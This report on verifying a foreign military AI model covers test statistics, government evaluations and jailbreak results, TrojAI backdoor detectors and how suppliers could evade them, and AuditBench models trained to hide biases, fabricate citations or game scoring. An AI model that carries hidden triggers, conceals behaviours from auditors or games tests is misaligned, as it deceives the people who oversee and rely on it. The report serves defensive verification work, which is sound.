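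The model's confidence scores can be accurate in the ally's tests and badly wrong elsewhere. If half the ally's images showed warships, a score of "90 per cent" meant that the image multiplied the odds of a warship by nine, from even to 9 to 1. In the navy's waters, 10 vessels in 1,000 are warships, so the odds before anyone looks at the image are 10 to 990. The same image raises them to 9 × 10/990 ≈ 0.09, a probability of about 8 per cent. This calculation assumes that each kind of vessel looks the same in both places, but ice or a different radar could change how they look.

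The navy can correct for the difference if the ally reveals what share of its images showed warships. The ally would disclose very little about its data by sharing this number. If the ally refuses, the navy can recalibrate the model using its own labelled images.

### What a clean result proves

Even a model that makes many small mistakes may never make a certain dangerous one in testing. Take the case in which it reports a passenger ferry as a warship with more than 95 per cent confidence. The navy runs n recorded ferry encounters, and this never happens. If the true rate of the error is p and the tests are independent, the chance of a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that would still leave a 5 per cent chance of a clean run, solve:

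(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so **p ≈ 3/n**. This is the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate. If the true rate were any higher, the navy would have had less than a 5 per cent chance of seeing no failures.

The number of tests grows quickly as the requirement becomes stricter. The last column assumes that the patrol ships meet 100 ferries a month:

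| Failure rate to rule out | Clean tests needed | Time to record them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 3 months |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 2.5 years |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 250 years |

Shore radars and archives could shorten these times, but not enough to make the last row feasible. One failure raises the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so the navy would then need about 4,700 tests to support a claim of 1 in 1,000.

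The tests must also be independent. Fifty images of the same ferry on the same crossing count as little more than one test. If the navy's 5,000 images come from only 300 encounters, the bound is closer to 1 in 100 than to the 1 in 1,700 that would apply if all the images were independent.

Engineers faced this problem long before machine learning. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), by Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA, considered aircraft software, where the usual target was no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. By the 3/n rule, confirming that rate would take 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Ten thousand copies running at once would still need about 34 years. The paper also rejected combining several separately written programs and multiplying their failure rates, because experiments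 had found that such programs often fail on the same inputs. The same objection applies to a navy that hopes to gain certainty by running two allies' models side by side.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). They calculated that a program that has run for some time without failing has only about an even chance of running that long again without failing, if you know nothing else about it. Likewise, a model that passes 3,000 tests has only about an even chance of handling its next 3,000 encounters without failing. Stronger claims need other evidence, such as knowledge of how the developer built the system, which an ally may withhold.

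These limits matter less if the model only advises. An officer with binoculars will catch many false warnings about ferries, so a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 may be good enough, and the navy can test for that. If a weapon tracks contacts on the model's label alone, the navy might require a rate below 1 in 100,000, which its own tests could not confirm.

### Why testing misses a hidden trigger

The 3/n bound holds only for inputs like those in the test. A million clean tests show that the model fails on fewer than about 3 in a million inputs of that kind, but a backdoor's trigger may be far rarer. If a trigger occurs by chance in one input in a billion, the probability of meeting it at least once in a million tests is:

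1 − (1 − 10⁻⁹)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.001

That is 0.1 per cent. The navy would need about 3 billion tests for a 95 per cent chance of meeting the trigger at least once. An enemy that knows the trigger can fit the reflector to every warship it sends. The failure rate on ordinary traffic would then not predict the failure rate on those warships.

Testers can try triggers they think are likely. Testing 200 modifications, such as reflectors, paint patterns and unusual lights, on 100 images each would require only 20,000 runs. This is worthwhile because a physical trigger has to be something an enemy can put on a ship, but it covers only the triggers the testers think of. The staff model is harder to check this way, since any phrase, date or combination of words could be a trigger.

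The US House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, similarly warned that the behaviour and security properties of Chinese models can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect.

### American tests of Chinese models

CAISI's evaluations of Chinese language models are among the best-documented cases of a state testing foreign models without their training data. They cover open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, from a country that CAISI's government regards as an adversary. The findings are therefore less applicable to an ally's classified model than the methods are.

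In September 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of America's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 public and private benchmarks. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely than leading American models to follow malicious instructions. In simulations, these agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole passwords. With a common jailbreaking technique, which words requests to get around a model's safeguards, the same model answered 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, against 8 per cent for the American models.

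The evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 is more relevant to a navy that has only a supplier's word. DeepSeek's own results put the model level with American models released about two months earlier. CAISI (2026) found it closer to GPT-5, which was about eight months old. Anthropic's Opus 4.6, one of the models that DeepSeek's figures had roughly matched, gives a useful comparison:

| Benchmark | Access to the questions | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
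|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | Public | 91% | 90% |
| Science problems (FrontierScience) | Public | 72% | 74% |
| Software repairs (SWE-Bench Verified) | Public | 79% | 74% |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | Semi-private | 63% | 46% |
| Translating programs (PortBench) | Private | 60% | 44% |

DeepSeek was within 5 points of Opus on the public tests and 16 or 17 points behind on the others. One possible explanation is that DeepSeek's training data included material from the public tests. But the private tests also cover different skills, and two models that both score near the top of a test can't differ by much. DeepSeek was also 14 points behind on a public hacking benchmark, although CAISI estimated that score from a subset of the tasks. Developers also publish the results that flatter them, whereas CAISI had committed to its set of benchmarks before it saw the scores.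 Whichever explanation is right, a navy should run tests the supplier did not choose.

CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and the DeepSeek models and ran them on its own servers, so the developers saw none of the questions and could not replace the model during a test. It used a compressed version of GLM-5.2 because Z.ai appears to serve that version to its customers. A navy with a sealed unit could also hide its questions from the developer and prevent a replacement, but a navy that reached the staff model over the ally's connection could not.

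American suppliers let CAISI test their models' capabilities without the separate filters that normally block dangerous requests, and test safeguards with the filters on. The navy could ask the ally for the staff model in both forms, to learn whether its safety depends on the model itself or on a filter that a later update might remove.

### Criticism of the American tests

When the 2025 results came out, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that "American AI dominates" and called reliance on foreign AI dangerous. A navy could reasonably question whether testers who work under him can be impartial. Eric Hartford objected in *The Demonization of DeepSeek* that the evaluation contained no evidence of malicious code, backdoors or stolen data.

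Hartford's point is a fair correction to the political claims. A model that outsiders can easily trick is insecure, but that doesn't make it an instrument of the state where its developers work. But the lack of evidence doesn't clear the model, because tests of this kind would almost certainly miss a well-hidden trigger.

The comparison of safeguards is also uneven. In the GLM-5.2 assessment, the American models ran with their developers' filters switched on, while the Chinese models ran without added filters. This comparison is sensible for someone who plans to download a Chinese model and run it without adding filters, but it is a poor measure of how the models themselves differ. CAISI notes that the developers' own online services may give different results.

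However, CAISI has also published findings that favour Chinese developers. It reported that V4 Pro was cheaper to use than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, and that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released. The detailed results therefore seem more reliable than the minister's summary. The navy should likewise judge the method and numbers behind an ally's test results separately from the announcement.

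### Governments testing together

In July 2026, CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) jointly tested Kimi K3, a Chinese model, before its developer released the weights. They ran only some of their cyber tests because of how the model was hosted (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, while the best American models completed 28.5.

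The model finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. This shows that it can do so, but the result is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from under 1 per cent to about 45 per cent. On another benchmark, the model did not achieve the most serious kind of break-in on any of the 41 tasks. Even if those tasks were a random sample of all such tasks, a success rate of up to about 7 per cent could produce that result, by the 3/n rule. The institutes rightly called their assessment preliminary.

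Larger groups have concentrated on testing methods. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* describes a first exercise, led by the United States, Britain and Singapore, as a proof of concept for joint testing. Singapore, Japan and Britain led the next exercise, which examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages. The Australian Department of Industry's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) lists contributors to it from Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya and South Korea.

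A third exercise, in July 2025, tested agents, which are AI programs that plan and carry out tasks using other software. The EU's AI Office was one of three members to run the cyber security tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025).

These exercises give a small navy ready-made methods, especially for testing the staff model in the navy's own language. They do not assess any allied military model or provide labelled radar images, which are scarce and needed to test the ship-recognition model.

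### The AI Model Arena

Britain's AI Model Arena uses black-box testing in military purchasing. The Defence AI Centre's *Launching the AI Model Arena* says the platform can assess up to 100 models at once for performance, reliability, robustness and security, using requirements drawn from the Ministry of Defence's AI directive, JSP 936. The platform builds on earlier work in which the Royal Navy compared several suppliers' models side by side.

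Advai (2025), the company that helped to build the platform, explains that suppliers submit trained models through a common connection and that all are put through the same tests. These cover normal conditions, edge conditions and attacks. A foreign developer could take part in such a scheme without revealing any training images.

By September 2026, the ministry was using the Arena for a competition to find software that recognises military objects for autonomous land drones. The Ministry of Defence's *DDAITF/008 Computer Vision Capability* (2026) sets out three stages. Suppliers first submit models for testing, and those who progress then work with military users and more representative data. The last stage, planned for early 2027, is for developing and demonstrating the chosen models. Neither the launch announcement nor this notice contains scores, so they don't yet show how well the Arena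 distinguishes safe models from unsafe ones.

The Defence AI Centre expects that the automated tests will eventually give the same insight as more intensive reviews in much less time. That seems optimistic, because the same announcement describes the Arena as a way to choose models for further work before more comprehensive testing.

Choosing the best of many models also inflates the winning score. If 100 models each recognised exactly 90 per cent of warships, their scores on a test of 400 independent images would have a standard deviation of about 1.5 percentage points from chance alone. If the models' errors were unrelated, the winner would score about 94 per cent without being any better than the rest. The Arena also gives suppliers feedback to help them improve their models, but this gradually reveals the test. A navy that picked its ship-recognition model this way should test the winner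 again on images that no supplier has received feedback on.

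## Inspection of the model's weights

The 3/n bound covers only inputs like those in the tests, so a rare trigger can go unnoticed however many tests a model passes. A navy that has the weights can also look for traces of tampering inside the model. Much of the evidence on how well this works comes from TrojAI, a programme that IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, began in 2020. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the programme's final report, explains that TrojAI concentrated on finished models because many organisations, like the navy, get their models from someone else and can see little or nothing of the training data.

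### How TrojAI tested its detectors

NIST ran the programme as a series of contests. For each round, evaluators trained a batch of models on one kind of task and planted backdoors in about half of them. They made 19,264 models, ranging from networks with a few small layers to language models with 9 billion weights. The tasks included recognising traffic signs, finding objects in photographs, answering questions about a text, steering through a simple game and spotting malicious files.

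The triggers also varied, and included coloured shapes on a traffic sign, phrases, and colour filters over a whole image. Some worked only on one class of object or in one part of the picture. In one example, the model found every zebra in a photograph except the one with a small patch on it. A similar trigger in the ship-recognition model would keep a marked warship from appearing on the watch officer's screen.

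Research teams built detectors using some of the models, which were labeled to show which ones had backdoors. They sent the detectors to NIST, which ran them on models the teams had never seen, using machines cut off from the internet. This prevented the teams from finding the backdoors by hand or learning the triggers from the test models. NIST also held back another set of models to check whether teams were gradually tuning their detectors to the test. Later rounds supplied fewer examples, sometimes only one clean model and one with a backdoor, which is closer to a navy's situation when it has a single foreign model.

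The main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a detector gives a higher suspicion score to a randomly chosen model with a backdoor than to a randomly chosen clean one. Random guessing has an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect detector has an AUC of 1.

### Weight analysis

Weight analysis looks for unusual statistics in the weights, without running the model on any input. It usually has four steps:

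1. Collect many similar models, some clean and some with known backdoors.
2. Calculate statistics for each layer, such as the average weight, the spread and the largest value.
3. Train a simple classifier to tell the two groups apart by these statistics.
4. Calculate the same statistics for the suspect model and run the classifier on them.

A method from the University of California San Diego looks for traces of tampering in the last layer of a recognition model, where each possible answer has its own row of weights. Suppose a trigger makes the model label any picture a trawler. The model must then link a much wider range of features to "trawler" than to the other answers, so the "trawler" row tends to build up unusually large positive weights. An inspector can add up the weights in each row and look for an unusually high total. This works for triggers that affect every kind of picture, but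 a trigger that affects only warships would probably leave a fainter trace.

Weight analysis is fast. One team's detector checked a whole round of small malware-detection models in about ten minutes. But its success depends heavily on what the inspector knows about the model's origins. If the developers further trained a public network, the inspector can subtract that network's weights and study only the changes. The effect of a backdoor is harder to pick out in models trained from random starting weights, because those models differ from each other everywhere.

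One team's detector scored 0.54, barely better than guessing, on small digit-recognition models trained from random weights. The team then sorted the weights in each block by size, so that the arbitrary order of the neurons no longer mattered, and the score rose to 0.87. But sorting also discards information, and it lowered the score from 1.00 to 0.80 on one group of models that had started from the same public network. The navy should therefore ask the ally which public network, if any, its developers started from. The answer would reveal very little about the classified images.

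Large models are harder to inspect in this way. A network with far more weights than its task needs has room for a backdoor that changes each weight only slightly, and these changes can look like ordinary variation.

### Trigger inversion

Trigger inversion works backwards from the damage a backdoor would do. The inspector picks a wrong answer, such as "trawler", and a computer searches for a small change to the image that makes the model give that answer for warships. For a trigger in the form of a patch, a typical search is:

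minimise over m and p: (1/n) Σ L( f( (1 − m)·xᵢ + m·p ; θ ), t ) + λ × (size of m)

Here the xᵢ are n clean images of warships and t is the answer "trawler". The mask m marks the part of the image that the patch covers, and p is the pattern on the patch. The number λ sets how strongly the search favours small patches. The computer keeps the weights θ fixed and adjusts the images to suit them, which is the reverse of training.

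The inspector has found a possible trigger if a patch the size of a mast reflector makes the model classify nearly every warship as a trawler. The result is unremarkable if the patch has to cover a third of the image. The navy can test a possible trigger by adding the patch to other images, or by building the reflector and putting it on one of its own ships. Weight analysis gives the navy only a suspicion score, without a possible trigger to test.

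The search needs the weights and some clean images, so a navy with 5,000 labelled images of its own could run it without using the ally's images. The ally may insist on supervising the work, partly because weights can reveal fragments of the training data.

For models that find several objects in one picture, existing methods needed about 50 hours per model to try every combination of answers and patch positions, but one TrojAI round allowed only ten minutes. A team led by Purdue University first narrowed the search to the few pairs of classes most likely to be involved, and its program finished in a few hundred seconds. On 594 models, the program's average accuracy was 0.94, compared with 0.61 for older methods adapted to the task.

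Text is harder to work with than images because a computer cannot change a word slightly, the way it can make a pixel slightly redder. The teams got around this by inserting a weighted mixture of all the words in the vocabulary, then gradually forcing the mixture towards a single word.

Trigger inversion works best when the trigger is small and always looks the same. It can fail if the trigger is complex, varies, or looks like ordinary data, or if several triggers lead to the same wrong answer.

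### Scores by task

The table gives the best AUC that TrojAI's teams reported with each approach. A dash means that the report gives no result for that approach in that round.

| Task | Round | Models in the test set | Weight analysis | Trigger inversion and related methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | Four rounds, 2020–21 | 100 to 288 | – | 0.91 to 0.93 |
| Sentiment of a text | Two rounds, 2021 | 480 and 504 | – | 0.94 and 0.95 |
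| Mixed language tasks | January 2022 | 420 | 0.77 | 0.92 |
| Finding objects in images | August 2022 | 144 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Image classification | September 2022 | 216 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| Malicious PDF files | December 2022 | 120 | 0.99 | – |
| Finding objects in images | February 2023 | 185 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Simple game | July 2023 | 238 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Answering questions | August 2023 | 240 | 0.97 | – |
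| Malicious Android apps | November 2023 | 120 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Malicious network traffic | February 2024 | 48 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Large language models | April 2024 | 12 | – | 1.00 |

The last column includes some methods that don't reconstruct a trigger. For the simple game, for example, the detector measured how the model's decisions responded to small changes in its input. Each score is the best of several attempts, so the scores somewhat overstate performance.

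The two rounds on object detection are the most useful comparison for a navy. The August 2022 round used one dataset and two network designs, and trigger inversion and weight analysis both scored 0.96. The February 2023 round used a wider variety of datasets and designs. Trigger inversion still scored 0.93, but weight analysis fell to 0.75. A detector that has learned what one family of models normally looks like performs much worse on a mixed group.

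A navy with only one foreign model has no related models to compare it with, so it should probably start with trigger inversion. If it knows the network design, it could also train clean and altered models on its own images and compare the foreign model with them. In an experiment on small models that recognise clothing, 20 comparison models were enough for a score above 0.95. Those networks had only three or five layers, and a ship-recognition model would probably need more comparison models.

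### Triggers that nobody planted

Some triggers that inspectors find are accidental. If nearly all the cows in the training images stand on grass, a model may learn to treat grass as a sign of a cow. Reese and colleagues call such faults natural trojans. A ship-recognition model might similarly learn to treat gulls behind a vessel as a sign of a trawler, because the ally's aircraft usually photographed its trawlers while they were hauling in fish, which attracts gulls.

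Natural trojans cause many false alarms. The Purdue team developed a further check, Ex-Ray, to filter them out. It first identifies the internal features that distinguish two classes in clean images, such as the hull shapes and deck equipment that separate warships from trawlers. It then compares these features with those the suspected trigger activates. If the trigger mostly reproduces the normal differences between the classes, it is probably natural. Ex-Ray improved the accuracy of one existing detector by 17 to 41 per cent.

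NIST's evaluators also made their models as accurate and as resistant to small changes in the input as they reasonably could, so that detectors would not mistake ordinary errors for backdoors. If an ally's developers took less care, the navy should expect more false alarms than in NIST's tests.

An accidental trigger is about as dangerous as a planted one, because an enemy who finds it can exploit it just as easily. The navy should therefore report the patch as a fault that needs fixing and ask the ally to help explain it. An accusation of sabotage would need further evidence, such as records of who changed the data or the weights.

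### Using a detector on a new kind of model

A detector that works on image models often fails on language models. TrojAI's teams could reuse the general idea but had to redo much of the work for each new domain.

NIST took detectors from three image-classification rounds and ran each on the models from the other two. Several that did well in their own round did badly in the others, even though the task was similar. One group's later entries did better on the other rounds, perhaps because its researchers had by then seen more kinds of model. Some detectors did work on models they weren't built for. For example, one built for one version of the simple game scored 0.98 on a randomised version without any adjustment.

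The early image rounds used traffic signs pasted onto street scenes, which are very different from radar and infrared images of ships. Before trusting a detector, the navy should train a few of its own ship-recognition models, have a separate team plant backdoors in some of them, and see how many of the backdoors the detector finds. The ally could run the same test with its classified images and report the score.

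### What an alarm means

Suppose 1 per cent of the models on offer have a backdoor, and a detector catches 90 per cent of these but raises a false alarm on 10 per cent of clean models. If the scores of clean and backdoored models follow bell curves of the same width, these rates correspond to an AUC of about 0.965, close to TrojAI's best result for object detection.

Out of 10,000 models, 100 have a backdoor, and the detector flags 90 of them. It also flags 990 of the 9,900 clean models. The chance that a flagged model has a backdoor is therefore:

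90 / (90 + 990) ≈ 8 per cent

The detector clears 8,910 clean models and misses 10 with a backdoor, so the chance that a cleared model has a backdoor is:

10 / (10 + 8,910) ≈ 0.1 per cent

An alarm is a reason to examine the model more closely, but not to reject it. If the navy ran a second detector with the same error rates and independent errors, a model flagged by both would have about a 45 per cent chance of containing a backdoor. In practice, the same natural trojan may set off both detectors, so it is better to reconstruct the trigger and test it.

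A clean result cuts the estimated risk of tampering from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 900. But this estimate treats tampering as a random defect, an assumption that does not hold for a determined supplier.

The supplier chooses whether to tamper with the model, so the share of bad models in some wider population is weak evidence about this one. The 90 per cent catch rate is also unreliable, because it was measured on backdoors that other people planted. A supplier who wants to avoid detection can run the published detectors before delivery and keep changing the model until it passes. Researchers in TrojAI have shown that an attacker can get past detectors that rely on trigger inversion.

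The table shows how much the results depend on these assumptions. The false-alarm rate is 10 per cent throughout.

| Risk before inspection | Backdoors the detector catches | Risk if it flags the model | Risk if it clears the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 8% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 10% | 1% | 1% |
| 20% | 90% | 69% | 3% |
| 20% | 10% | 20% | 20% |

If a supplier reduces the catch rate to the false-alarm rate, the inspection gives the navy no information. The navy can make such a reduction harder by keeping its choice of detectors secret and building some itself.

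Detectors are more useful against attackers who have less control over the model. An enemy who slips a few images into a public dataset does not know which developers will use it or how they will train their models, and cannot check the finished model. Such an enemy may well be the more realistic threat for a navy that trusts its ally's government but worries about contaminated data.

### A limit on every inspection

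Better detectors cannot catch every backdoor. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient examination can find certain backdoors, even with full access to the weights and the training data.

An examination is "efficient" here if it still finishes in a practical amount of time as models grow. The proof for inspectors with full access covers two simple kinds of model. One uses random Fourier features, a method that passes the input through randomly chosen waves and then applies a simple classifier. The other is a network with a single hidden layer of ReLU units, a basic type of artificial neuron. A separate proof covers any classifier for inspectors who have only black-box access.

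A modern ship-recognition model has many layers, so the proof for full access does not apply to it. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether the proof extends to other popular training methods. They nevertheless conclude that anyone who uses a classifier from an untrusted party must assume the risk of a backdoor. Their proof for black-box access supports this conclusion when the buyer can only query the model, but for a buyer who has the weights of a deep network, the conclusion is a sensible precaution that has not been proven.

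Even if the ally agreed in negotiations to release every training image, the navy could not rule out a backdoor, because the proof holds even when the inspector can see the data. The navy still has other good reasons for requesting it.

The navy could instead try to make a backdoor harmless without finding it. One method adds random noise to each image before the model processes it, which can mask a small trigger. The navy has to know roughly how large a change the trigger makes to the image. A supplier who knows what noise the navy will add can design a trigger that survives it. Enough noise to stop a large trigger may also make the model useless on ordinary images.

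### Removing a backdoor

If the navy does find a backdoor, throwing the model away may be a painful choice, particularly if the ally spent years collecting the images. In 2022, IARPA extended TrojAI to cover repair as well as detection. The teams tried retraining models on clean examples, cutting out suspicious neurons, and filtering or correcting suspicious inputs while the model runs. NIST scored the results with a measure called fidelity:

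fidelity = (reduction in the trigger's success rate / original success rate) × (accuracy after repair / accuracy before repair)

A repair that halves the trigger's success rate and keeps 90 per cent of the model's accuracy scores 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45.

For image models, one team's best method cut the trigger's success rate to 7 per cent with little loss of accuracy. Simply removing weights left the success rate at 24 per cent and reduced the accuracy of clean models to 51 per cent. The better method was trained on 288 other image models, half of them with backdoors, so a navy with one foreign model would have to create a similar collection first.

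Language models proved harder to repair. In a snapshot of the leaderboard, triggers still worked about 66 per cent of the time after repair by the entry with the best fidelity. Reese and colleagues consider complete removal an unsolved problem because defenders cannot be certain that nothing remains.

A repaired model is also a new version, so the navy would have to test it again. If the original had no backdoor, the repair would take effort and reduce accuracy somewhat for no benefit.

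### Large language models

TrojAI's final report describes large language models as a "security crisis" that traditional detection methods cannot handle. Two teams had perfect scores in the language-model round of April 2024, but that round used a different kind of backdoor from the kind the report warns about.

In that round, a trigger made the model produce one fixed sentence. The Purdue team looked for the sentence instead of the trigger. Its program, BAIT, tried each word fragment in the vocabulary as the sentence's beginning and checked whether the model continued with unusual certainty. A model trained to produce a fixed sentence will continue this way because each word makes the next almost certain. In a wider test on 125 models, BAIT had an average AUC of 0.98, compared with 0.61 for older methods.

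BAIT relies on the probabilities that a model gives to possible next words. An ally could provide these remotely without handing over the weights. The Purdue team also ran BAIT on three closed models accessible only through OpenAI's service.

But the round's test set contained only 12 models, all developed from the same version of Meta's Llama. A backdoor in the staff model could make every summary about a certain country slightly more favourable rather than produce a fixed sentence, and the trigger could be a subject or a turn in the conversation instead of a phrase. There are far too many possible inputs to search. The perfect scores show that inspectors can find one crude kind of backdoor, and they should check for it, but the report's general pessimism is justified.

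### Auditors with different access

Inspectors can also question a language model to find out whether it has a hidden aim. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) measured how much different kinds of access help.

Researchers trained 56 versions of a Llama model with 70 billion weights, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One behaviour was favouring Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions, and another was inventing citations when asked for sources on AI safety. The researchers then trained the models not to disclose these behaviours. An automated investigator, built on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, audited each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the hidden behaviour at the end of each audit, which succeeded if any guess was right.

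| What the investigator could use | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat, including control of the model's standing instructions | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus direct control of how the model's text begins or continues | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| The same control, with another AI model writing many varied prompts | 51.6% to 58.0% |
| Chat, plus tools that read or change the model's internal activity | 22.3% with the least successful tool; none matched the best black-box tools |

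The best method did not need the weights, but the investigator had to give the model raw text to continue instead of using the question-and-answer format of a normal chat window. A supplier's connection might not allow this, so the navy should ask for it in the contract.

Audit success depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the models. Across all the tools, audits succeeded 51.3 per cent of the time on the easiest group and 22.2 per cent on the hardest. The easiest models had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, while the hardest had learned it from example conversations and had been trained more strongly not to confess. On the hardest group, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. A navy that doesn't know how someone trained a hidden behaviour into a model cannot tell which success rate applies.

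The model whose behaviour was most like a backdoor gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. Ordinary chat rarely exposed this behaviour, and none of the tools for examining internal activity helped. The investigator succeeded by making the model write the user's side of the conversation. The model produced users who said they worked at Anthropic, which gave the investigator a clue. In the two groups with weaker training against confessing, this method worked in 15 of 16 attempts and 14 of 16 attempts.

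Weights may still be useful to an auditor despite these results. The investigator often had good evidence and failed to use it. For a model that cheated on programming tests, one tool pointed to features connected with programming competitions, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles. For a model biased against AI regulation, the tools for internal activity helped a great deal. Chat alone exposed the bias in 1 of 16 attempts, and the best of these tools raised that to 14. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that more capable investigators may narrow the gap.

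In other respects, the experiment was easier than a real audit. Every model had something to find, and the investigator knew it, so the success rates do not measure how often an auditor would flag a clean model. The investigator also had ten guesses, which an auditor of the staff model would not have.

Two contests between human teams in 2025 also had mixed results. In one, run by Samuel Marks and colleagues, three of four teams discovered that a model had a hidden aim of exploiting flaws in how its answers were scored. In the other, run by Jordan Taylor and colleagues, black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests.

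The weights may be most valuable when the inspector also has an earlier version of the model. Julian Minder and colleagues gave an automated investigator a comparison of a model's internal activity before and after further training. The investigator identified the subject of that training much more accurately than investigators who could only ask questions. If the staff model began as a commercial product, the navy should ask for the weights of both versions. If the original developer refuses to release them, the navy should ask the ally's inspectors to make the comparison.

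## Cryptographic and hardware attestation

After testing and inspecting a model, a navy still has to know that its ships run the same file. The simplest tool for this is a hash, a short string that a public formula computes from a file. The widely used SHA-256 formula turns a file of any size into 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. Altering a single weight gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same one. The navy can record the hash of version 3 after its trials, and a technician on each ship can compute the hash of the installed file and compare the two.

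A digital signature also identifies the sender. The ally signs the hash with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. If an enemy alters an update on its way to the ships, the check fails. But a bad model passes the check if the ally signed it, and an enemy who steals the private key can forge valid signatures.

### Commitments

A hash also lets one side commit to a file without showing it. If the ally sends the hash of its weights before the navy chooses its test images, the ally cannot later swap in a model tuned to those images. The navy can send the hash of its test set in return, so it cannot change the images after seeing the score.

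Short facts need more care. Suppose the ally commits to the number of its images that show ice by hashing the number alone. The navy could hash every number up to a million and find the match in seconds. The ally therefore adds a long random number r:

commitment = H(value, r)

It reveals the value and r together if it later decides to open the commitment.

For a large collection, the ally can hash each image, then hash the hashes in pairs until only one remains. This structure is called a Merkle tree. To prove that an image belongs to a committed set of a million, the ally shows the image and about 20 hashes from the tree.

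A plain hash cannot distinguish a small repair from a complete replacement, because either one changes the hash entirely. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, note that AI developers often alter a model between outside testing and release. They suggest secure audit trails, which record each change so that an outsider can check whether one model is a slightly modified version of another, but warn that such trails still have security problems to solve.

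The technician's comparison works only if the navy can read the file. A sealed unit computes its own hash, and one built to deceive could display the hash of version 3 while running version 4. The navy could keep 500 test images, record the model's exact confidence scores and repeat the test after each delivery. Changed scores would reveal most updates, but not an alteration that affects only images with a hidden trigger.

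### Three stronger claims

An ally that keeps its model and data secret may want to prove more than the identity of a file:

1. these test results came from this model;
2. this model came from this committed dataset;
3. this dataset has a stated property, such as at least 300 images of each class of corvette.

The ally can let a cleared inspector watch the work, run it on hardware that signs a record of it, or produce a mathematical proof.

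### An evaluation inside protected hardware

A trusted execution environment (TEE), or enclave, is a protected area of a processor that hides data from the machine's operator. It can also produce an attestation, a signed statement of which software it ran. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a protocol for testing a secret model with secret questions. Between the navy and its ally, it might run like this:

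1. Both sides approve the software. The ally checks that it cannot copy the weights out, and the navy checks that it counts mistakes correctly.
2. The enclave starts and creates a fresh pair of encryption keys. The chip signs a statement containing the public key and a hash of the software that has started.
3. Each side compares this hash with the software it approved, and checks the signature against the chip vendor's public key.
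4. The ally encrypts its weights so that only the enclave can open them. The navy does the same with its test images.
5. The enclave decrypts both, runs the test and releases one overall result.
6. The chip signs a statement that links the hashes of the model, the test program and the images to the result. The enclave then shuts down, and its memory is lost.

In the published design, the developer doesn't have to see the test program. The enclave runs the program in a sandbox, which stops it from interfering with the rest of the system. Two governments using this design would probably both insist on reading the test program.

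The same method can cover later use. An enclave loads the model, runs it only if its hash matches the one in the test record, and attaches a signed statement to each answer. This would solve the problem of a sealed unit that reports its own hash, if the navy trusts the chip.

The navy would need recognition rates for each class of vessel and for ice, as well as an overall score. But it would learn more about the model's weaknesses from every extra figure, and a program allowed to release thousands of numbers could secretly encode the model's weights in them. The two sides would have to agree in advance on perhaps a dozen figures.

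### What the prototype cost

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves and used it to test a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion weights on 500 prompts from each of three public benchmarks. The enclaves could use only ordinary processors, not the graphics processors (GPUs) that normally run such models.

| | Enclave | Same processor power, no enclave | GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
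| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Accuracy on general-knowledge questions | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |

Based on the prices Schnabl and colleagues report, the enclave cost about 48 times as much as a GPU. They give the ratio as 21.7, but that figure is for the ordinary processor without an enclave. The prototype would take about three days to write 1,000 summaries of 500 tokens (words or word fragments) each, compared with about 40 minutes on the GPU. They expect that an enclave on a suitable GPU could reduce the overhead to about five times.

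The overhead matters less for the ship-recognition model, which is probably much smaller. Even at ten seconds an image, a test on 5,000 images would finish in 14 hours.

The lower accuracy is a more serious problem. To fit the model into the enclave, the team stored each weight in only 4 bits, and also gave the model less text to work with than the GPU version had. An enclave can attest that a compressed model came from the full one, but not that the two behave alike. The navy should therefore field the same compressed version it tested.

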